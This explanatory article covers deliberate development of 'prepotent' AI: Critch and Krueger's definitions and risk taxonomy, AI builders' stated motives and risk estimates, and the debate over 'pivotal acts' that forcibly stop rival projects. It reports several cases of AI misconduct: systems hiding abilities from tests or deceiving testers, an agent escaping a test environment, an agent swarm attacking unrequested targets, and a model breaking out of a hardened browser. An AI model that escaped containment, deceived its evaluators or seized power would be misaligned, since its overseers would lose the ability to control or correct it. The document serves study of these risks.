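# Deliberate Development of Prepotent AI: Why Some Groups Build It Knowingly and What Deters Them

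## What is prepotent AI, and when is building it deliberate?

Prepotent AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world at least as much as humanity has, and that no group of people could stop once it was in use. The term comes from Andrew Critch and David Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions concerned with human extinction. In English, "prepotent" is a rare word for very powerful or predominant. Related words in several Romance languages also mean overbearing or despotic.

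Development of prepotent AI is deliberate when a company, a government or a smaller group builds an AI system while knowing or suspecting that it is, or will become, prepotent. Accidents with powerful technology, by contrast, often begin with people who do not understand what they have made. A group that builds prepotent AI deliberately need not be hostile or careless. It may expect the system to protect the world or organize it better, and its only mistake may be one technical judgement.

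### The two conditions

Critch and Krueger call an AI system prepotent if its deployment would meet two conditions. First, it would change the Earth at least as significantly as everything humanity has done so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Second, no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the change, even if all of them suddenly agreed that they should. People might still be able to steer a prepotent system to some extent, since altering the course of the change does not count as stopping it.

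The clause about agreement makes the definition strict. In *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), a Future of Life Institute interview about the report, Critch gave the example of electricity, which would be very difficult to give up, though humanity probably could if every human wanted to. In the definition, a "system" is any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not they cooperate. A single model could therefore be prepotent, and so could an economy of automated firms that nobody designed as a whole.

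Critch and Krueger suggest that any one of three capabilities might be enough to make an AI system prepotent. One is technological autonomy, the ability to outdo the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals in new research. A system with that ability could build prepotent systems, or expand its own activities until people could contend with them no better than animals can with human industry. Critch describes this more plainly as a factory that makes more factories, invents its own materials and eventually defends itself with nuclear weapons.

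A machine needs much less capability to become prepotent through fast replication. A virus can kill a large animal without being more intelligent in any natural sense, because it only has to get past the immune system. A machine that copied itself and used up physical resources faster than civilisation could respond would likewise not need to be more intelligent than humans, though Critch finds this less plausible than runaway manufacturing.

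Social acumen, the skill of manipulating people and nations into ceding control of their resources, fits the definition awkwardly. Critch imagines a system so good at threats and offers that people cannot coordinate long enough to stop it, even though they all want to. But the second condition assumes that people have already agreed to act together. A system that only kept people divided would therefore not meet it, though one that had already persuaded governments to give up control of their armies and power stations would.

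Technological autonomy also involves recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, which then do the same. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes the end point as a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and writes, "We are not there yet." By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, but people remained much better at choosing what to work on.

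METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that gains in Anthropic's benchmark scores that now take one year would previously have taken two. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with code, "with substantial uncertainty". Salvaggio notes that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful. Even a system capable of complete self-improvement would not be prepotent as long as somebody could still switch it off. Anthropic worries that such self-improvement might make losing control more likely. A system that improves itself could also become prepotent before its developers have measured how close it is.

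### Transformative, superintelligent, misaligned

The foundation Open Philanthropy uses "transformative AI" to mean AI with an impact comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. This is roughly the first of the two conditions for prepotence. Prepotent AI is therefore one kind of transformative AI. Critch's example of a transformative system that isn't prepotent is an AI door-to-door salesman that covers the world's roofs with cheap solar panels. It would end the need for fossil fuels and upset geopolitics, but people could stop it by agreeing not to answer the door.

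Superintelligence overlaps with prepotence but is a different concept. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 1998 as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". That definition describes a system's abilities, whereas prepotence describes what happens to the world after the system is deployed. A system that replicates quickly could be prepotent without being very intelligent. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would probably be unstoppable, but Critch and Krueger read his argument as depending on AI systems that approximate rational agents, which they preferred not to assume. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a commentary on ARCHES, raises but does not answer the questions of whether there could be a superintelligence that people were able to stop and whether it would still threaten their existence.

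The distinction between prepotent AI and superintelligence matters because most recent writing on deliberately building dangerous AI focuses on superintelligence. Arguments about superintelligence apply to prepotent AI only where the system could not be stopped. For example, a government deciding whether to build a superintelligent adviser faces a different choice if it could later shut the adviser down.

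Alignment is the problem of making an AI system behave in accordance with the values or intentions of the people it serves. The idea is fairly clear for a single user but much less so for humanity, whose members want incompatible things, and Critch said he found it confusing at that scale. Critch and Krueger therefore based their definition on survival. Misaligned prepotent AI (MPAI) is prepotent AI whose deployment would create conditions in which the human species cannot survive. Critch would have preferred "unsurvivable", since "misaligned" implies a value judgement, but some early readers liked "misaligned" better.

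A prepotent system only has to keep people alive to avoid counting as misaligned prepotent AI (MPAI), even if they are miserable, or comfortable but powerless. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) set a higher bar by counting the full disempowerment of humanity as an existential catastrophe.

Each category also leaves people with fewer options than the last. After they deploy a transformative system, people may still be able to reverse the change. If the system is prepotent, they can at most steer the change, and if it is MPAI, they can no longer prevent their own extinction.

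### The human fragility argument

Critch and Krueger think that a prepotent system would probably kill everyone unless its builders took great care to prevent this. The system would not have to be hostile, because people can survive only in a narrow range of conditions. They need oxygen, liquid water and complex food, and they can tolerate only limited variation in temperature, air pressure and radiation. Machines can work in conditions that would kill people, and already do so under the sea, in space and on Mars. A prepotent system would change the Earth on a global scale, and by definition nobody could undo the change, so any one of these conditions could keep shifting until people could no longer survive. Each particular route to extinction is unlikely, but there are many, and any one would be enough.

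Suppose, for illustration, that survival requires twenty conditions, each with a 95% chance of staying within bounds. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all twenty hold is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36%. The argument is weaker if they are not independent, and they may not be. A system that reliably looked after people would protect all twenty at once, and a builder can aim for such a system rather than pick one at random.

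Critch and Krueger accept this. They write that the danger depends on which prepotent systems developers are likely to produce, which in turn depends on how much coordinated effort goes into safety. They do not say how much effort would be enough. They contrast Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which implies that people should expect catastrophic failures by default in tightly coupled, complex systems, with research on organisations that have run hazardous systems for decades without incident.

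The argument against a careful builder has to rest on the loss of control. Critch said in the interview that people don't manage the planet perfectly either, but they can gradually correct what starts to go wrong, and they could still stop climate change if everyone agreed to. With a prepotent system, they get only one attempt. Critch compared the task to steering through a keyhole of habitable futures and concluded that nobody should build prepotent AI at all, but also allowed that aligning it might turn out to be easy.

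### Five ways to deploy an unsurvivable system

Critch and Krueger classify the ways someone could come to deploy MPAI, using a decision tree of up to four questions about the developers.

| Type of risk | Did a single team build it? | Did the team recognise that it was prepotent? | Did the team recognise that it was misaligned? | Did the team permit its deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a. Uncoordinated development | No | – | – | – |
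| 1b. Unrecognised prepotence | Yes | No | – | – |
| 1c. Unrecognised misalignment | Yes | Yes | No | – |
| 1d. Involuntary deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1e. Voluntary deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In types 1c, 1d and 1e, the developers know how powerful their system is. In type 1a, this is less clear. In the example that Critch and Krueger give, one group runs a powerful system that lacks some key ability, and another group publishes an algorithm that supplies it. Neither group built the resulting system, but some members of both may have foreseen it and carried on because their own incentives encouraged them to. Critch thinks most of the likeliest risks are of this kind. If he is right, deliberate development is probably the smaller part of the danger.

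In type 1b, a team underestimates what its own system can do. The system may be prepotent before deployment, or become so afterwards by interacting with the world. Tests can miss this if the system's behavior hides its abilities. Misalignment is then likely too, because the team designed its safety measures for a weaker system.

In type 1d, the developers know their system is deadly and don't want it released, but it gets out anyway. They might be studying it to learn how to defend against it, and then a colleague makes a mistake, hackers steal the code, or the system finds a way to be deployed. In type 1e, the developers release it voluntarily, out of indifference, malice or confusion.

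Type 1c is the central case of deliberate development. A team builds a system that it realises or suspects is prepotent, intends to use it to make a positive and permanent change to the world, and overrates its alignment. Critch summed up this type in the Future of Life Institute interview as "I tried to take over the world and I accidentally destroyed it." The team could make this error through careless testing or because the system's behaviour deceives the testers. *TASRA* (2023), a later taxonomy that Critch wrote with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, extends the scheme to harms short of extinction. Its counterparts to types 1b and 1c are AI impacts that are "bigger than expected" and "worse than expected", respectively. In the "worse than expected" cases, developers often wanted a large impact from the start.

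The tree covers only MPAI, so it has no branch for a team that does everything the type 1c team does but gets the alignment right. Critch described that outcome too: an unstoppable system that builds infrastructure around the world for people's health and education, perhaps for ever. Before deployment, the two teams look the same. Both understand their system's power, mean well and trust their safety work, so the team whose system will kill everyone also believes its system is aligned. Critch thought that people, after enough reflection on human autonomy, might judge any system they could not stop to be fundamentally wrong, even an aligned one.

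### Suspecting, knowing, developing, deploying

Hardly any developer will know for certain that a system is prepotent, since the only conclusive test is a failed attempt to stop it. Deliberate development therefore has to include building a system that the developer only suspects is prepotent. A case from cybersecurity shows the difference between suspecting and knowing. OpenAI expressed suspicion in August 2026, when it announced that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities" under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in September the company concluded that its Astra model had crossed the critical threshold, after tests in which Astra broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. The threshold concerns hacking,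 and crossing it does not make a model prepotent.

Astra also shows the difference between developing a model and deploying it. When OpenAI explained what the Critical threshold meant and how it was preparing for release, the model had been built and tested but not yet launched. At that stage a developer can still decide against deployment.

With prepotent AI, that stage may never come. If a system already in use becomes prepotent, Critch and Krueger count that as a deployment event, just like a launch. A company that keeps improving a released system could therefore deploy prepotent AI without anyone deciding to, though it could still know it was heading that way. Perrigo (2026) reported in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* that OpenAI and Anthropic both warn of the dangers of self-improving AI and are both working to build it.

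## What reasons do the builders give?

Sam Altman gave two of the main reasons before OpenAI existed. On 25 May 2015, when he ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, he wrote to Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he added, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, and OpenAI opened that December. The founders' emails became public after Musk sued, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them.

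### From Google to authoritarian states

In February 2016, when Google's DeepMind was the leading AI laboratory, Elon Musk wrote that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". He and OpenAI's other founders thought the remedy was for more groups to build AI. His co-founder Greg Brockman planned to tell *Wired* that many AI agents of about equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check.

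Within two years the founders were using the same argument against each other. In 2017 they discussed turning OpenAI into a for-profit company, and Musk wanted initial control of it. That September Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create such a dictatorship. They wrote that it was a bad idea, for the same reason, to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator, and Musk broke off the talks nine minutes later.

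The rival could also be a country. In July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a news story about China's plan to lead in AI by 2030, and warned that China would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work. Brockman replied that OpenAI should become a for-profit company in 2018 and later a government project.

Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to found Anthropic with several colleagues, now makes the argument about authoritarian states in general. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that if Anthropic and others did not build the technology, humanity would lose its benefits or authoritarian powers would get it, but that building it too fast would be reckless. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

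Anthropic's answer to the dilemma is to build at the frontier, but carefully. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger of AI development depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models, and so is not fixed. He says a careful company that succeeds commercially can push others to copy it, because researchers and customers prefer it, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". He concedes that it works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

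He also insists that it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Yet a few paragraphs later, he argues against a pause partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. A company that accepts this argument has a reason to hurry, since it has to finish before its rivals do.

OpenAI has added reasons over the years without dropping the first one. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI argued that superintelligence would lead to a much better world, and that trying to stop it would be risky and difficult because it gets cheaper every year and more groups are trying to build it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and Brockman argue that human empowerment is the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. They cite scientific discovery, new treatments and defence against cyberattacks.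 They also write that commercial competition helps prevent a concentration of power, which is close to what Brockman wanted to tell *Wired* ten years earlier.

In the statement, Altman and Brockman also promise that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Taken literally, this promise rules out most prepotent AI.

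Leaders of other companies are less consistent about the danger. In 2023, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Musk, who founded the rival company xAI that year, testified in April 2026 that AI "could kill us all", according to Fortune (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called Musk's fears "hysterical" in 2016 and expected machines to stay subservient unless people really messed something up. In a 2025 letter, he wrote that superintelligence was in sight and promised to put it in the hands of individuals. Microsoft says it is pursuing a "humanist superintelligence" that serves people, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks as Microsoft Unveils ‘Humanist AI’*.

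Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, named AGI as the company's goal in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He spoke of curiosity and of China's need to contribute original research after years of following others. A developer can have reasons like these without seeing itself as protecting anyone. If it also doubts the danger, it is more likely to build prepotent AI unknowingly than deliberately.

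### What each reason takes for granted

The builders give five kinds of reasons. Each supports building prepotent AI only if a further assumption is true, and the builders often leave that assumption unstated.

| Reason | Who gives it | What must also be true |
|---|---|---|
| Someone will build it anyway | Altman in 2015, OpenAI in 2023 | One more builder does not bring the system closer or make it more dangerous |
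| Better us than them | OpenAI's founders about Google, Amodei about authoritarian states | Whoever builds the system can decide what it does |
| Safety work needs frontier models | Amodei | Lessons from weaker models hold for a system that nobody can stop |
| The benefits are too large to forgo | Amodei, OpenAI | The benefits require such a system, and waiting for them costs more than it saves |
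| It will protect us from other dangers | Amodei, OpenAI | The protector is less dangerous than the threat |

The history of OpenAI counts against the first assumption. In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, then at Tesla, warned Musk that if OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google but kept publishing its research, it "might in fact be making things worse", because Google could copy every advance and apply it at scale. OpenAI did go on to compete, but former OpenAI employees then founded Anthropic and Musk founded xAI, so an attempt to check one dominant developer ended with at least four competing developers. Nobody can say how fast Google would have moved alone, but the founders' decision to start OpenAI changed the number of competitors, which they had treated as outside their control.

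Brockman himself pointed out the limit of "better us than them" when he wrote to Musk in January 2018, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." If nobody knows how to align a prepotent system, it will be equally deadly whoever builds it. The builder's character matters only once alignment works well enough for the system to reflect the builder's intentions. It then matters a great deal, and outsiders would have to trust the winner. Even among OpenAI's founders, such trust had lasted less than two years when two of them began to worry about a third.

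Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach safety researchers much about deception or loss of control. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Their research value is a good reason to have built them, but not a reason to build much stronger ones soon, and Amodei does not use it as one. He now argues that an extra year or two of research before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

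We can roughly estimate how long it is worth delaying AI to make it safer. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of a world population of eight billion. Even if AI would prevent all those deaths, a year's delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 10% would only have to expect a year of safety work to remove about a thirteenth of it. A delay of more than about thirteen years would lose more lives than it saved, even if it removed the whole 10%.

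The benefits are therefore a strong reason to build advanced AI eventually, but only a weak reason to build it sooner rather than later. This reasoning includes only people alive today and rests on the generous assumption that AI would end death altogether. Many of the benefits may not require prepotent AI. A system that designs medicines, for example, can be transformative even if people can still switch it off.

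Builders also cite protection. Amodei expects AI to be among the best tools against other AI that is built carelessly or used maliciously, and OpenAI mentions cyber defence. These tools can stay under human control, so this kind of protection doesn't require unstoppable AI either. Protection is a reason to make a system unstoppable only if the builder wants it to end the danger from all other AI systems.

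### How much risk insiders accept

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and left the industry. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans' in the next* reports that he expected systems that could hack anything and acquire real power and resources. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon's complaint was that the companies' safety work could not withstand competitive pressure, not that it was fake. Researchers saw the hazards and carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

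Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed at the company, replied the next day that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger believed that Anthropic was doing what it could, but admitted that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on course to find one. Spread evenly over ten years, a 10% risk is about 1% a year.

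Other leaders have given figures in the same range or higher, though for different outcomes. At an Axios conference in September 2025, Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. In February 2025, Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the chance of annihilation was about 20%.

These estimates are high but not eccentric. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, and the median answer to the main question was 5%. People who know how to build AI are not necessarily good at forecasting its effects, and the answers changed noticeably with the wording. The researchers also answered in 2023, before AI models did much of the work of building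 their successors. Still, the survey shows that many researchers outside the frontier companies, with no stake in any one company's claims, share the concern.

A builder can estimate the risk at 10% and still think that building lowers it. Amodei's case for founding Anthropic was that the company could make the overall risk lower than it would be otherwise. If the risk would be 12% without Anthropic and is 10% with it, then working there saves lives in expectation. The decision depends on the difference between the two numbers. But nobody can observe the world without Anthropic, and builders rarely publish an estimate of the risk in that world.

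### Profit, prestige and influence over the rules

The builders also have less noble reasons. The best evidence for a profit motive comes from Brockman's private notes, which a judge quoted when she sent Musk's case to trial. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in September 2017 Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Two months later he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions". According to Newsday, he testified in 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money.

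OpenAI has written that it had to change its structure to attract enough capital for its mission, and the emails support this. In July 2017, when OpenAI had 55 employees and 600 specialised chips, Sutskever estimated that AGI might take up to $10 billion in hardware. A jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

In the email about dictatorship, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that the prospect of financial return in two or three years had driven their decisions, and that this was why they had not pressed the question of who would control AGI. "We thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" they wrote. They still believed in the danger, but the money had made it easier not to think about it, and they noticed this only when they were about to sign. This seems a more realistic account of how profit influences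 builders than the idea that they only pretend to be concerned.

Anthropic faces similar pressure. It listed its shares on 19 November 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission.

Prestige and recruitment are harder to separate from belief in the mission. When DeepMind threatened to outbid OpenAI for its first employees, Altman told Musk that the new team felt great and was saying that DeepMind unfortunately did not have "do the right thing" on its side. Brockman later called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". Sutskever wanted to share research openly at first because it helped with hiring, but expected to share less as AGI came closer. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which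 of Anthropic's practices won them over. A noble mission clearly helps a company compete for scarce researchers. It also brings in people who believe in the mission and may object in public when the company's leaders seem not to, as Coxon did.

Critics also suspect that the warnings are a way to shape regulation, and Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of this. An email from June 2015 gives the suspicion some support. In it, Altman told Musk that they should hold back a planned letter calling for regulation until their own laboratory was under way. Altman could then release it with a message saying that, now that they were doing this work, he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed.

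Some rules may favour the company that proposes them. Paperwork and licence fees burden small competitors most, so a large company may gain by supporting them. A ceiling on capability, which Altman and Brockman proposed in November 2026, would restrain the leading companies first. There is therefore less reason to suspect self-interest when a leading company supports a ceiling, unless it sets the ceiling just above its own next model.

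### The objection that AI is a normal technology

Some sceptics think the builders are sincere but wrong about what they are building. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to be about as important as electricity or the internet, and to remain a tool that people control.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products and adopting those products. A new method can appear suddenly, but hospitals, banks and power companies adopt products only as fast as they can reorganise their work, test for errors and satisfy regulators. They therefore expect the effects on the economy to take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People give an AI system most of its power by connecting it to other systems,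 and they can decline to do so. On this view, a system may become transformative, but people never lose the ability to stop it. If so, the builders' talk of superintelligence exaggerates the importance of their products.

Events since 2025 have weakened part of this case. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) mentions an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis among the reasons for the current alarm. Human ability is evidently not a ceiling, at least in mathematics. But the proof does not refute the argument about slow adoption, because it did not depend on institutions such as hospitals or power companies adopting AI.

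The disagreement is about whether AI must be adopted before it becomes dangerous. Amodei describes two ways it might become dangerous sooner. A company can use its AI models to build better ones faster, without outside customers. AI agents can also act without permission. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

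Even that would fall short of prepotence, because people could eventually shut the computers down. The incident shows that agents can take power nobody gave them, which counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, but it does not show that agents could keep that power against determined opposition. The objection is therefore still a reason to doubt that prepotent AI is close, but a much weaker reason to think that a company trying to build it, with AI doing more and more of the work, could never succeed.

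### What would show that the builders mean it?

Outsiders can learn little about a company's motives from its warnings and safety teams, since a company that wanted only profit and good recruits would have both. Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, observes that most AI leaders who publish such warnings then go back to building more powerful AI. More than 1,000 people signed a letter in July 2026 about "a real risk" of losing control, including Amodei, senior researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta, and OpenAI's chief scientist. Thompson guesses that the builders have convinced themselves they have no choice.

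Private statements are better evidence than public ones because they are harder to explain as publicity. In private messages to each other, OpenAI's founders expressed fear of a dangerous AI in the wrong hands. Altman's first email is weaker evidence than it looks, since he was writing to a possible donor known for such fears. The September 2017 letter is stronger evidence because Sutskever and Brockman had a financial interest in keeping Musk and risked losing him by objecting to his control.

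The way a builder's views change can also suggest whether they are sincere, since a belief held for convenience tends to change whenever it gets in the way. Between 2015 and 2018, OpenAI's founders moved away from openness and from a purely nonprofit structure, and they came to fear China as a rival as well as Google. Throughout, they still concluded that they should build AGI. Each change had a respectable argument behind it, but nearly all of them gave OpenAI more money or more freedom. Amodei's change of mind about slowing down, by contrast, goes against his company's commercial interest.

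A sincere builder should also make sacrifices before an accident forces it to, in proportion to the risk it claims to see. OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost", but only after an agent escaped from a test environment. Anthropic postponed training its next model without an accident forcing it to, and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the promise to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

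The clearest sign would be a builder saying in advance what would make it stop. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. That condition is too demanding, because nobody is likely to prove that safe AI is impossible. Hubinger admits that Anthropic has no plan yet, but even that does not come close to meeting it. A company that took a 10% risk of extinction seriously would build the next system only after showing that it was safe enough. Altman and Brockman accept this in principle, since they want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold. But Constantin notes that they do not say where the first threshold should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

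## Could one safe system be used to stop all dangerous ones?

Building a safe AI system does not make other groups' systems safer. To protect the world from dangerous AI, a group with a safe system would also have to stop others from building dangerous ones. Some researchers have argued that the first careful group should use its own AI to do this through what they call a pivotal act, a single large action that ends the danger from all other AI projects.

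The idea comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI (2017) described its mission as ensuring that smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact on the world. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for a pivotal act in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons he expects AGI to kill everyone.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky spreads the argument over several items of his list. Put in order, it runs as follows:

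1. AI that can destroy the world will spread. Chips are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. Two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. If the most powerful developers all hold back, they only delay this.
2. Sooner or later one of these developers will be careless, and one is enough to kill everyone.
3. A weak system won't prevent this. A sponge is perfectly safe, but building a sponge does not stop another company from destroying the world six months later.
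4. People can't prevent it without advanced AI either, because those who want to stop AI development face opponents who are about as capable as they are.
5. So the first careful group has to use its own AGI to stop the others, while few or none of them have one.

Yudkowsky adds that any AGI able to do this would itself be dangerous: "There are no pivotal weak acts." He compares such a system to a nuclear core that melts down unless its design actively prevents it. The group would also have to align the system correctly the first time, since a serious mistake would leave nobody to correct it.

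His usual example of a pivotal act is to use swarms of microscopic machines to burn all GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He uses it to show roughly how much power a pivotal act would take, though he thinks it slightly overstates the requirement. All the real options he knew of were also politically unacceptable, so he picked an example that he could truthfully say he did not advocate.

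Yudkowsky writes that he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. This is reasonable only for someone who believes, as he does, that nearly everyone will die otherwise.

A pivotal act does not strictly require prepotent AI. A system that its operators could still switch off would not meet Critch and Krueger's definition, because one group of people could stop it. But the system would have to overpower every government and company that resisted, so only its operators could stop it, and only if they had aligned it well enough to obey them.

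### Why the term is guarded

*Pivotal act*, an entry on the alignment reference site Arbital, defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The entry calls this a guarded definition, meaning one that people will be tempted to stretch but should not.

Suppose a funder who fears human extinction offers grants for AI safety. A researcher who wants a manageable project applies to study how self-driving lorries will affect drivers' jobs. The researcher argues that unemployment could slow economic growth, which could make countries more hostile and an AI arms race harder to prevent. Each step may be true, but drivers' jobs are only one of many influences on relations between countries. If the funder defined AI safety loosely, they would pay for research that universities would have done anyway.

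Arbital illustrates the threshold for a pivotal event with a pack of cards that is dealt until an ace appears. The aces are superintelligences, some red and some black. An event that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal. One that slows the dealing by 1%, or raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, may be welcome but isn't pivotal. The entry also lists proving the Riemann hypothesis as an achievement that would not be pivotal.

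Some pivotal acts would not involve attacking anyone. In one of Arbital's examples, a limited AI copies fifty human researchers into software and runs them 10,000 times faster. Each calendar day would give them about 27 years to work on alignment. They might still fail, but they would no longer be racing the rest of the world.

*“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes people for stretching the term to cover anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter points out that a delay can be pivotal if someone also has a plan that will work in the time gained.

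### Critch's critique

Andrew Critch, who co-wrote ARCHES, had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that an AI company with AGI should forcibly shut down all the others, and he responded to them in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). By force he meant violating property or the norms of public communication, or threatening to. For example, a company might hack into competitors' computers and destroy their data, send tiny robots to wreck their hardware, or generate media campaigns to get them shut down legally.

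Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction. He also agrees that if the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one, but he would replace "the group allows" with "the world allows". With that change, it no longer follows that the group must stop the other projects by itself, by force and at the last minute. Long before a company has AGI, it will probably develop other capabilities that surprise people. It can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible, and those outsiders can help bring in regulation.

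Critch also thinks that intending a pivotal act does harm even if the company never carries it out. The company would have to hire people willing to take a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and other institutions would then not want to work with it. Inside the company, the sense of "us against the world" would weaken as the team grew and people left, and colleagues would start to suspect anyone who disagreed. In his later post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch adds that a chief executive would have reason to fear employees who are willing to violate other companies' boundaries for the greater good, because they might also walk out with the AGI on a thumb drive.

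Rivals would hear of the plan from former employees and others. They would fear for their property and even their lives, since an attack on their hardware could go wrong and injure them. They would also see that whoever finished first would decide how everyone else approached safety. Both concerns would make them work faster and take more risks. If the company got a powerful system, it would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves.

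An example with invented numbers shows why the harm from the intention matters. Suppose careless developers have a 90% chance of killing everyone if nobody stops them, and governments have a 30% chance of stopping them in time. The risk is then 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. Now suppose a company's plan for a pivotal act frightens its rivals and alienates governments, which cuts the governments' chance to 10%. The risk rises to 81%. If the company's own system has a 70% chance of killing everyone, the company will conclude that it should act because 70% is less than 81%, even though the risk would have been only 63% if it had never had the plan.

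### Who should hold the off switch?

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy computer hardware quickly in an emergency, such as devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse without a nuclear explosion. People could use them against an AGI that had escaped onto the internet, or against a country that was building one unsafely. Attacking hardware directly would do less damage than using explosives or brainwashing campaigns.

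He opposes AI companies planning to build and use these weapons themselves. The AGI that recommended or carried out the attack might be deceptive or otherwise misaligned in ways its developers didn't understand. A public authority could keep a shutdown device without competing in the race, so its device would not show rivals that a competitor meant to destroy them. Rivals might still fear the device, particularly if it belonged to a hostile country.

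The most common reply to Critch was that outsiders would not act in time. One commenter wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. The commenter argued that people who favour pivotal acts generally imagine a world like the present one, in which they worry about extinction and most organisations do not. Saying that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help them if they can't persuade the United Nations to do it. The commenter agreed with Critch that advocating aggressive action is harmful, but thought that his opponents were pessimistic about institutions and had not committed a fallacy.

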